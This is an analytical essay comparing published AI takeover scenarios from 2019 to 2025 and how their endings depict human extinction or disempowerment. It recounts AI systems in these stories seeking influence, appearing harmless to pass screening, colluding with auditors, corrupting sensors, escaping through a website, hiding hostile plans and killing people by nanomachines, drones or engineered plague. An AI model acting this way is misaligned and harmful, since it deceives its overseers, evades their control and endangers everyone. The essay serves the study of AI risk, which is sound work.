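# How detailed AI takeover stories depict the end of humanity, 2019 to 2025

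## What the stories are and how their endings can be compared

An AI takeover story is a step-by-step account, usually set a few years ahead, of how AI systems could gain control over the course of the world against human wishes. AI researchers and commentators have published these stories since 2019. Some are as long as a novella and include dates, invented companies and revenue figures, while others fill a page or two inside a longer argument. The best-known ones come up in debates about human extinction, but not all of the stories end with everybody dead. In many of them, people lose control of events, and the author leaves open, or never raises, the question of whether anybody dies.

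### Why people write them

Hundreds of scientists and public figures have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and people often reply, "But how?" Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* mainly to answer that question. Another reason they give is that a published set of stories makes the subject easier to bring up. The first person to raise such a scenario in a policy meeting may look like a fantasist, even if everyone privately finds it sensible.

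The general press took up the same question in September 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asked it almost word for word after researchers at the AI company Anthropic spoke publicly of a chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. The article answered only in general terms, saying that a rogue system might evade oversight, copy itself, help make weapons or attack infrastructure.

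Scenario writers find that level of generality unsatisfying. Eli Lifland is one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, the most widely discussed of the stories. In a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), he complained that many people spoke of "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. He said a concrete scenario gives critics something to disagree with and helps people who accept it decide what to work on. It also reaches readers who would never finish an abstract argument. In *AI 2027* itself, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) write that they could have said only that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win, but they thought the exercise would then lose most of its value.

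The cost is that any particular detail is probably wrong. Lifland concedes this freely.

### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction, omnicide

People who argue about AI "doom" often mean different things by it. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios noted, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Four narrower terms distinguish these meanings.

*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control over the world's course against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee, a technology journalist, discuss a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its directions to do the physical work. Lee hopes that people would refuse, but the example shows a takeover in which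 everyone is alive and the AI needs them alive.

*Disempowerment* means that people lose the ability to steer events but may stay alive. It can happen without a seizure of power. In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the money to change the world. They keep their property but have no effect on anything, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

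*Extinction* means that no human being is left alive, whatever the cause. If births stopped and the last generation died of old age, that would be extinction even though nobody was killed. Critch and Tsimerman leave this case out because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing.

*Omnicide* is the killing of all or almost all people. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, rival states program "red lines" into fleets of military drones. One violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone. The intent to kill comes from the states' defence policies, not from an AI.

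Omnicide, the killing of almost everyone, can fall well short of extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

### The texts

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that failure would probably involve AI spreading widely through the economy and people gradually losing control over a period of years. He contrasts this with the picture he opens with, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The best-known version of that picture is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once nobody can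 stop it. Christiano wrote that if AI progress were fast enough, his own expectations would move back towards this older picture.

Later authors have taken up both pictures, and they write in three forms. A forecast is the author's best guess at what will happen. An illustrative story shows one way in which things could go, without a claim that they probably will. Other authors make a general argument and add only a sketch of the ending. The main texts are these:

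- Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like* (2019): an argument with two sketches, one of a slow loss of control and one of a sudden breakdown.
- Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021): an illustrative story about an automated economy with many competing companies.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022): an argument with a very short sketch of the ending.
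- Jan Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025): an argument that people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and the state with no attack.
- Joshua Clymer, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025): an illustrative story.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, *AI 2027* (April 2025): a forecast with two endings. In the "race" ending the United States keeps racing China and everyone dies; in the "slowdown" ending humans keep control.
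- Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures* (2025): a set of illustrative stories, sorted by whether anyone intends the killing and, if so, whether the intent lies with states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025): a book-length argument with an illustrative story inside it.

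The label "forecast" is open to dispute. Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* team, told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging, but Kokotajlo said the events remained the team's best guess. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommended reading it as both a forecast and speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI companies. The team's method fits the forecasting label fairly well. They wrote the scenario one period at a time with no ending fixed in advance, threw it away and started again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Readers can therefore fairly hold the team to its dates, although the method doesn't make the scenario accurate.

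### Five questions to ask of an ending

The ending of a takeover story begins when people can no longer win and runs to the last state the author describes. In *AI 2027*, Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, while the killing in the race ending comes in 2030. In Christiano's slow version, there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Five questions make it possible to compare such different endings.

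1. **Who dies, and who is left?** The answer has to come from the story and not from its author's reputation or general views. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50 per cent, yet he co-wrote an ending in which one does. ("Misaligned" describes an AI whose goals differ from those its makers meant it to have.)

2. **By what means?** Some authors choose a weapon. Others need none: in one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a machine economy covers farmland with solar panels because that pays better than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. An author who relies on a weapon has to explain how it reaches everyone. In the farmland scenario, what needs explaining is why nobody with power stops the process.

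3. **Does the killing come before or after industrial self-sufficiency?** This is the point at which AI can run and repair its power supply, chip plants and factories without human workers.

4. **What does the AI want by then?** Christiano writes of "influence-seeking" behaviour, meaning behaviour that expands a system's own power whatever its task. The AI in *AI 2027* wants to keep doing research, keep growing in knowledge and influence and avoid being shut down, and it has about as much concern for human preferences as most people have for those of insects. Neither account involves hatred of people. So the author still has to get from the goal to the killing, since an AI that merely wants influence might have uses for people or might ignore them. Lifland gave the team's specific guess about the AI's goals perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

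5. **Which steps are missing?** All of these authors skip something, if only because they are describing the plans of systems more capable than themselves. Some omissions matter little and others carry the whole ending. When Filan asked why the AI in the race ending waits more than two years after winning, Lifland had a general reason to offer but said that the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

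### Why self-sufficiency matters

People make the chips that AI systems run on, maintain the buildings that house them, and operate the plants that supply their electricity. An AI that killed these people too early would lose its power supply and its source of new chips, and would then stop running.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turned this into a definition. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the machinery under its control, after every human suddenly died. To avoid powering down, the systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running, probably with swarms of robots. To multiply, they might at first make their software more efficient and so fit more copies on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers,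 etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need new science to get around shortages, and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI doesn't meet the definition just by being intelligent. It might be able to run a power grid with robots, but if people were still running the grid when they died, the AI might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra also expects a period in which AI does most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are. In a story that sets the killing in that period, the AI takes a serious risk.

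Vermeer reaches the same requirement through different reasoning. He lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to win human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. He includes the last because the first attack would not kill everyone. After society began to collapse, the AI would still have to act against the survivors, with nobody left to maintain its equipment.

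The race ending has a timetable built around this constraint. Its AI reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is much better than the best people at every mental task, at the end of 2027. It then spends 2028 and 2029 on an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. Lifland told Filan that the AI would lose very little by waiting, because it already has the situation under control, whereas a mistake about its industrial base could be fatal. He considered the objection that delay puts distant galaxies out of reach, but thought the loss was too small a share of the available resources to matter.

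Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how long such a wait would last in reality. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never does. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor, which AI progress could fix fairly quickly. Lee points to the hardware, particularly hands that can't match human touch and motors that wear out. Even if a robot could do 99 per cent of a job at a mine in Chile, someone would still be needed there to do the rest. He also doubts that textbooks contain everything needed to run a chip plant, since much of the knowledge is in the heads of the people who tend particular machines. Cotra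 replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable enough system could recover it by trial and error.

They also disagree about how many people an AI would need to keep alive if it took control before then. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly support a large AI population, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. Lee thinks the number would be closer to tens of millions. If either is right, an AI that took over early could not wipe out humanity right away and survive.

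An author who wants a quick ending therefore has to get around the constraint. One way is through new technology. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent system could skip factories and humanoid robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines that are partly biological. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably work something out but thinks it might take decades. Another way is to kill many people and keep the rest working. Lifland described a version of this to Filan, in which an AI releases a plague and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it.

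## 2019 to 2021: endings in which control is lost and death is left out or comes late

Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers use. In it, he describes a world in which nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Humanity goes out "with a whimper" in Part I and "with a bang" in Part II, but he doesn't describe AI killing anyone in either part.

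### Part I: measurable goals

Christiano starts by distinguishing tasks where success can be measured quickly from tasks where it can't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether his vote will lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is very good at the first kind of task, so Christiano expects it to widen existing gaps, such as the gap between fewer reported crimes and less crime, or between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

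People give AI systems targets that stand in for what they care about, and at first the targets work well enough. Later, companies profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces keep complaints down by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Laws seem to address real problems, partly because the same process has made people less able to see what the problems are. People notice some of this and correct the targets, which works for a while. But the systems grow too complex for people to correct by reasoning, so that job also passes to trial and error, guided by its own easily measured target. Eventually any large attempt at reform meets resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

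A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, and educated people would not agree that slowing down was necessary. Incomes would really rise for a while, and Christiano grants that people could reasonably disagree about whether the systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

By the end, people have lost any real ability to influence where society is going. Christiano writes that by the time "we spread through the stars", our current values are "just one of ...", and not a particularly strong one. The "we" implies that there are still people, or at least descendants of people, but he doesn't describe how they live or how many there are. Kulveit and colleagues described this kind of slow ending at much greater length in 2025.

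Some readers thought *What failure looks like* resembled ordinary life. In the comments, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations also chase whatever is easy to measure. He added that a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, so its advantage would lie with measurable goals. He conceded that this was his guess about what would go wrong and not a necessary feature of AI. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected Part I to turn out fine by default, because people could use better AI to improve their own reasoning.

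### Part II: a cascade of failures

The second part begins with training, which searches through a huge number of possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well, since doing the job well is a good way to get more influence. Its score therefore can't be used to tell it apart from a system that simply wants to do the job.

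Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such influence-seekers. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the makers intended is a narrow target. But training changes systems in small steps, and a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would arise by default. Screening might not help much, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

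At first these systems are useful and look harmless. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to stop anyone from decommissioning it. People deal with the small failures, possibly so well that they never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. Meanwhile they depend more and more on automation, until society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. From then on the influence-seekers have less reason to behave well, because they could gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from existing institutions.

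The trigger is likely to be some other crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response and make the crisis worse. This pushes more systems into conditions their training never covered, and frightened people make mistakes too. Afterwards humanity is left with powerful influence-seeking systems that it probably can't get rid of.

Christiano expected "lots of obvious destruction". It is hard to imagine a collapse on this scale without deaths, but he mentions none and names no weapon. He also describes a version without an open catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but the response fails for the same reason. He calls such outcomes "bloodless revolutions".

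Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that the systems would defect just because society could not recover if they did. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should police each other. He compared such a defection to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which nobody could undo but which is unlikely because the leaders cannot bind themselves to a joint plan. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Dai added that AI systems might also move early if they expected people to take their influence back. Ngo thought that coordination would be difficult among systems as powerful as companies but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries.

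When Ngo later reread the essay for examples to quote, he found it "all very vague". He couldn't tell what the failing systems were doing, whether they needed to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they had to cooperate, and he lowered his credence in the scenario. Christiano also doesn't say whether the AI systems are self-sufficient by the time of the collapse, or how they would survive it if they aren't.

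### Carl Shulman on the missing armies

The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about the essay for Vox and described Part I as being about human irrelevance rather than exactly about extinction. In his account of Part II, society breaks down and persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people still follow.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, blamed Christiano's wording for this. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, he wrote that such phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control. He argued that every army worth anything would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that even a united humanity could not overcome. The systems could take everything humanity owned, and Matthews's readers would not have learned that they might also kill the people.

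Christiano largely agreed about Part II. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still thought the ignored order was accurate. He did not stress robot armies because he thought failure would come before robots could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. He also thought that emphasising the war might lead readers to see unity as a solution, when it would only buy time.

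For Part I, by contrast, he thought people could probably build systems that actually avoid killing anyone, for example by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. In the failures he considered most likely, the videos still look fine after people have lost control, because the problem lies in facts too complicated for people to follow. He wrote that the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone is the goals that arise inside the system during training, which Part II covers.

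Even so, he expected a robot takeover to follow in the Part I world, perhaps about a year later. He admitted that Part I was misleading in this respect, especially the line about spreading through the stars. If there is a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects most of a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He had concentrated on those years because they were the last in which people could have acted. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, he wrote, that chance is long gone.

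The essay ends in disempowerment partly because Christiano chose to stop there. Part I does describe a future in which people live on without power, but that is not what Christiano expected to happen next.

Shulman doubted that the intermediate state would last even that long. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and reverse much of the damage. If they could no longer reverse the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. The only mixed outcome he could imagine was one where AI systems and their robot armies had taken over some countries, such as the United States and China, while others, such as Japan, kept theirs under human control, and both kinds of state survived. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, questioned whether armies were needed. She suggested that an AI could win mainly by persuasion and eliminate people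 only as an afterthought, once it had replacements for their labour. It might even look like voluntary euthanasia by everyone.

Christiano returned to the question in a December 2021 interview with Filan, who asked what such a world would concretely look like. Unless people were very careful, Christiano said, AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered, and humans would be a tiny minority that the systems could easily crush. Whether they would want to was a separate question, which people disputed at length in later years. He thought violence was most likely if people tried to switch the systems off or change course, but he expected that by default people wouldn't push back very hard. He compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing come of them, and can never find out who is responsible.

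### Critch's production web

Humanity does die out in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published at the end of March 2021. The post gives several concrete extinction scenarios, which Critch's earlier writing on the dangers of many interacting AI systems had lacked. No single person or machine causes the extinction in any of them.

The main story begins with office software that analyses a company's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to manage staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. This network, the "production web", can run without any input from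 companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have received "very generous retirement packages".

For a long time people find it hard to object to the web, because it sells them a wealth of goods very cheaply. Competition law that judges companies by harm to consumers offers no grounds for a case. Banks are too slow for the web, so it switches to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer have to please human customers. The story ends with them gradually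 using up or destroying what people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, "until humans can no longer survive".

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter ones give way or lose importance. His main point is that the ending is the same each time, because competition to produce more drives the process no matter who takes each step. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off and it hardly matters who is in front. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough to prevent the outcome.

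In a faster version, which spans little more than a year, programs make deals on their own behalf in a digital currency. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and later they give people free solar-powered houses. At the start of the second year, a news site announces that one of the programs has persuaded every nuclear-armed state to disarm. Lethal drones have visited some of the leaders to pressure them. The programs then cover the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories, each taking about six hours to assemble, and the story ends with the same depletion of resources.

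All these versions have trouble explaining why the companies' owners die. Every company has shareholders and directors who need to eat and breathe. If its software did what they wanted, it would presumably spend something on keeping them alive, which should be a small expense for such a large economy. Critch partly answers this by writing that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training that only loosely amount to "maximizing production". But then each company's AI is misaligned with its own owners, and competition explains why people gave it so much power but not why it lets them die. Critch also doesn't explain how farmland or oxygen is lost, though the solar panels in his later scenario with Tsimerman do explain the loss of food.

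The 2021 post also contains a much quicker ending, in which humanity dies in a war rather than through neglect. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate against any attack with total annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war "kills everyone". The outcome is the same in a variant where human officers read the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate. Critch tells this "flash war" in a few lines and doesn't explain how the weapons reach every last person.

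### Christiano's second story

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier and considered similar in many ways. He described a world in which alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so the story isn't a forecast. An "outer" failure comes from the target people set, while in an "inner" failure training produces a system that pursues some other goal.

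The story opens with an investment boom in which AI designs factories, robots build them, and people make a lot of money. Soon nobody can judge a factory design or a war plan on its merits, so people judge by results, which leads to some early accidents. The narrator's AI financial adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

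People respond sensibly to each of these problems. They penalise any gain that later proves fraudulent, audit the auditors, and also watch the city by satellite. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can see it. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone knowing whose they are. New rules and surveillance then make the attacks traceable, and people are safe again, though they don't understand how the rules work. Stopping would mean military irrelevance unless China stopped too. Most people are healthier and happier than before, by every measure they have.

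The weakness is that the only real aim of all this machinery is to keep trouble from ever being reported. AI watchdogs can still give warnings, but they can produce frightening stories about anything, and people can no longer tell the real ones from the bogus. An inspector who takes a factory apart finds components whose purpose nobody can explain. Eventually the systems hack or physically destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. To the machines, everything is now perfect, while people are "either dead or totally disempowered".

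The story ends with that "either … or", and Christiano doesn't settle which it is. The AI kills those who might interfere with the sensors. Once it controls what the sensors record, its goals don't depend on whether anybody else is alive. This ending is considerably closer to Shulman's view than Christiano's 2019 essay was. In their exchange, Shulman had asked what would stop an AI that aims for good-looking videos from tampering with the camera, a danger Christiano had described himself. Christiano replied that most routes to a corrupted sensor pass through stages that a weaker AI could catch, so this defence would fail only quite late. The 2021 story continues to the point where the defence fails.

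Christiano was sceptical that society would be as competent and unified as it is in his story. He thought another likely set of stories was one in which AI systems commit fraud and steal from people everywhere, and civilisation collapses much earlier and more messily. He also expected some researchers to find this failure "super implausible", naming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. If training gave the systems some other goal, they would usually strike sooner, and would only have to stop anyone from taking back what they controlled. It is harder to explain how so many systems, built for rival companies and states, fail together without one of them exposing the others. Christiano's answer is that people could no longer recognise a true warning, which may be enough to explain the last months but explains the earlier years less well.

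### Sorting the stories

By late 2021 there were enough of these scenarios to confuse people who worked on the subject. In *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) said they had been confused about how the stories related to each other. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, the first of the two posts they were introducing, sorts the stories by three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems have, including whether a bad goal comes from an outer or an inner alignment failure. Many systems take over in all of Christiano's and Critch's stories, while a single machine does in Bostrom's older picture. The two parts of Christiano's 2019 essay differ mainly in the systems' goals.

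None of the three variables is the number of people who die, since a takeover in Clarke and Martin's sense can leave everyone alive or everyone dead. The five questions from the previous section separate the endings differently:

| Story | Who dies | By what means | Before or after self-sufficiency | What the AI wants | Main missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Nobody in the text | None; people lose influence through manipulation | Left open | High scores on easily measured targets | How people live afterwards |
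| *What failure looks like*, Part II | No deaths in the text, though destruction suggests some | A cascade of failures, or ignored orders | Left open | Influence | How the AI survives the collapse |
| Critch, production web | Everyone, in the end | Loss of farmland, water and oxygen | After | Roughly, more production | Why companies let their owners die |
| Critch, flash war | Everyone | Automatic or ordered retaliation | Left open | Nothing beyond its task of detecting attacks and, in one version, retaliating | How the war reaches every person |
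| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Some who intervene; the rest are dead or powerless | Seizure of sensors, and force against those who resist | Probably after; robots already build factories and chip plants | Records that show no trouble | How rival systems fail together |

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett tried to find out which scenarios specialists considered most likely. In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied.

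Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed an unusual group, people who already worked on AI risk. Their replies are evidence about which story specialists favoured, but very weak evidence about whether any of the stories will happen. Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, compared the survey with earlier ones in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Müller and Bostrom had surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent. In a survey of 1,634 experts in 2016 and 2017 by Grace and colleagues, 5 per cent predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. Alexander noted that people who find the issue silly may not answer such surveys.

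The authors wanted readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", as a rough indication of what people find plausible, partly because the scenarios overlapped. Overlap is hard to avoid in stories like these. Christiano wrote that there is no clean line between a system whose target breaks down completely and one that was never pursuing that target. In his interview with Christiano, Filan gave the common definition of an existential catastrophe as one that limits humanity's possibilities about as drastically as extinction would. A respondent could therefore consider the ending of Part I the most likely existential catastrophe without expecting AI to kill anyone.

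## 2022 to 2024: endings in which everyone dies at once

In most of Christiano's and Critch's stories, people lose control over months or years. Two texts from 2022 describe a much faster end. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, published a short story in which an AI goes from a routine experiment to the apparent destruction of humanity within about a month. Eliezer Yudkowsky described an attack that kills everyone on Earth in the same second. That year Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for him, also argued that AI could defeat all of humanity. Neither described what would then happen to the people.

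### Branwen's empty headings

Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is openly fiction. He wrote it to help readers imagine a very fast takeover that relies only on kinds of neural network researchers already knew about. Its headings mark the time elapsed, from "1 Second" onwards.

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts running HQU, an experimental program that evolves to score well on a huge range of tasks, and goes out to the bars. Overnight, HQU develops a concept of itself as an agent in the world. It has read an old web page about "Clippy", an imaginary evil AI that wants to make paperclips, and it notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. At first it puts the probability that it is Clippy at about 0.001 per cent. But it also imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward, which would bring a reward so large that even a tiny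 chance of it affects HQU's choices. It begins to act slightly more like Clippy, treats this as evidence that it is Clippy, and escapes through a badly written website.

If nobody has noticed the escape, the AI's best plan is to hide for years. The researcher is asleep, but the AI can't be sure that nobody has noticed, so it moves quickly. Within about a week it steals cryptocurrency, buys computing power, infects a billion devices and sets people against each other online. It also uses hijacked drones to destroy a government supercomputer that has detected it. People shut down large parts of the internet, but too late to stop the AI from training a much more capable successor.

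The ending takes up roughly the last 7 per cent of the text. Branwen remarks that people are "especially simple" once the AI has turned them into "gray goo". In older science fiction, grey goo comes from a single tiny machine that can take any molecule apart. Branwen rejects this as physically infeasible and instead uses many kinds of nanomachine that spread and work together. He then lists things that people are not supposed to do, several of them concerning nuclear weapons, which hints at a nuclear war without describing one. He mockingly assures the reader that the AI only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", and adds in brackets that "The deaths, however, are real", but he never says how many people die.

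By the heading "1 Month", the AI's computers are safe from people, and only a threat from space could disturb it as it maximises its reward. So "the remaining ICBMs launch" all over Earth, apparently towards space. The word "remaining" suggests that somebody has already fired the others. The headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have no text under them.

A reader can reasonably conclude that nobody survives. It is less clear how a program that was renting computers a few weeks earlier comes to own factories. Branwen covers this in half a sentence about the AI manufacturing hardware for its own needs. He supports the story with an annotated bibliography of machine learning research, which is relevant to the AI's learning and hacking, but he gives the nanomachines only one paragraph.

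### Why Yudkowsky's attack is simultaneous

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists 43 points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He describes the killing in a few sentences in point 2. His general claim there is that a sufficiently powerful mind with some way of affecting the world will not find it hard to gain overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure.

In the example he usually gives, the AI gets access to the internet, orders biological materials, and persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to combine them. This produces a microscopic factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria". These are tiny machines, made of a diamond-like material, that reproduce using sunlight and elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and hide. His only description of the killing is that they "strike on a timer".

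The rest of the list depends on the attack leaving nobody to try again. In point 3, Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system intelligent enough to be dangerous, because if they fail, everyone dies and nobody learns from the mistake. He thinks people would find a solution within about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

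Yudkowsky had explained in 2021 how an AI would time its attack. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, had suggested that the end might come in slow motion, because an AI would care more about making sure of victory than about winning quickly. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought people would see nothing slow about it, because the AI would hide everything hostile while it raised its chance of success from 90 to 99 and then to 99.9999 per cent. It would attack only when the added safety from waiting was worth less than the distant galaxies slipping out of reach in the meantime. Lifland later weighed the same two considerations when he defended the long wait in *AI 2027*.

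Yudkowsky thought that once the AI was ready, it would kill everyone at the same moment so that nobody could respond. However carefully it had studied the world, somebody might have a countermeasure that had left no trace on the internet or anywhere else it could look, and a visible attack lasting a week would give that person time to use it. He thought people might spend their last week already doomed without noticing anything unusual. The AI would want to kill them because survivors could build a second AI that might be a real rival, and killing everyone was probably the easiest way to prevent this.

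He was much less confident about what would lead up to the attack. In his sketch, a young AI plots openly, learns to hide its plotting, perhaps copies itself onto the internet, and then waits. But he warned that the steps could come in another order, and that trouble might start earlier and more chaotically than he could foresee.

In *AGI Ruin*, the machines are already in everyone's blood when the timer runs out, so they don't have to enter every human body within one second, as one reader assumed when asking how any substance could reach people in the middle of a national park that fast. The harder part is the earlier spread, which Yudkowsky doesn't describe. The machines must reach every person on Earth, including people in submarines and at polar stations, without any doctor or laboratory finding one.

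### The dispute over diamondoid bacteria

In this story, the nanotechnology both kills everyone and makes the AI self-sufficient, since machines that reproduce from sunlight and air can presumably build whatever else the AI needs. A plague would do only the first. If such machines are impossible, or take decades to develop, the AI loses both its weapon and its means of surviving afterwards.

Yudkowsky wrote that there had been "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology could physically achieve. He had been using versions of the example for about ten years, and critics used to ask whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet. He noted that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a fair reply to those critics, but predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task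 than designing a working factory out of proteins, and nobody has built anything like the machines he describes.

In 2023 the blogger titotal published *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, which investigates whether such nanobots are a deadly threat or a dead end. The post starts from the claim, made by some people who worry about existential risk, that a malevolent AI that wanted to be certain of destroying humanity would invent molecular nanotechnology, although it could also consider nuclear war or a pandemic. titotal examined the state of the technology and asked Philip Moriarty, a professor at the University of Nottingham, about experiments in mechanosynthesis, the building of structures by mechanically putting atoms or molecules in place.

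The objection is strongest on speed. Something physically possible can still take many years of failed experiments to achieve. Even an AI that thought very fast would have to wait for materials to react, find out why a batch had failed and order another, and people could notice this while they could still stop it. Yudkowsky's story works only if the AI can get from an order over the internet to a working factory with little or no visible trial and error.

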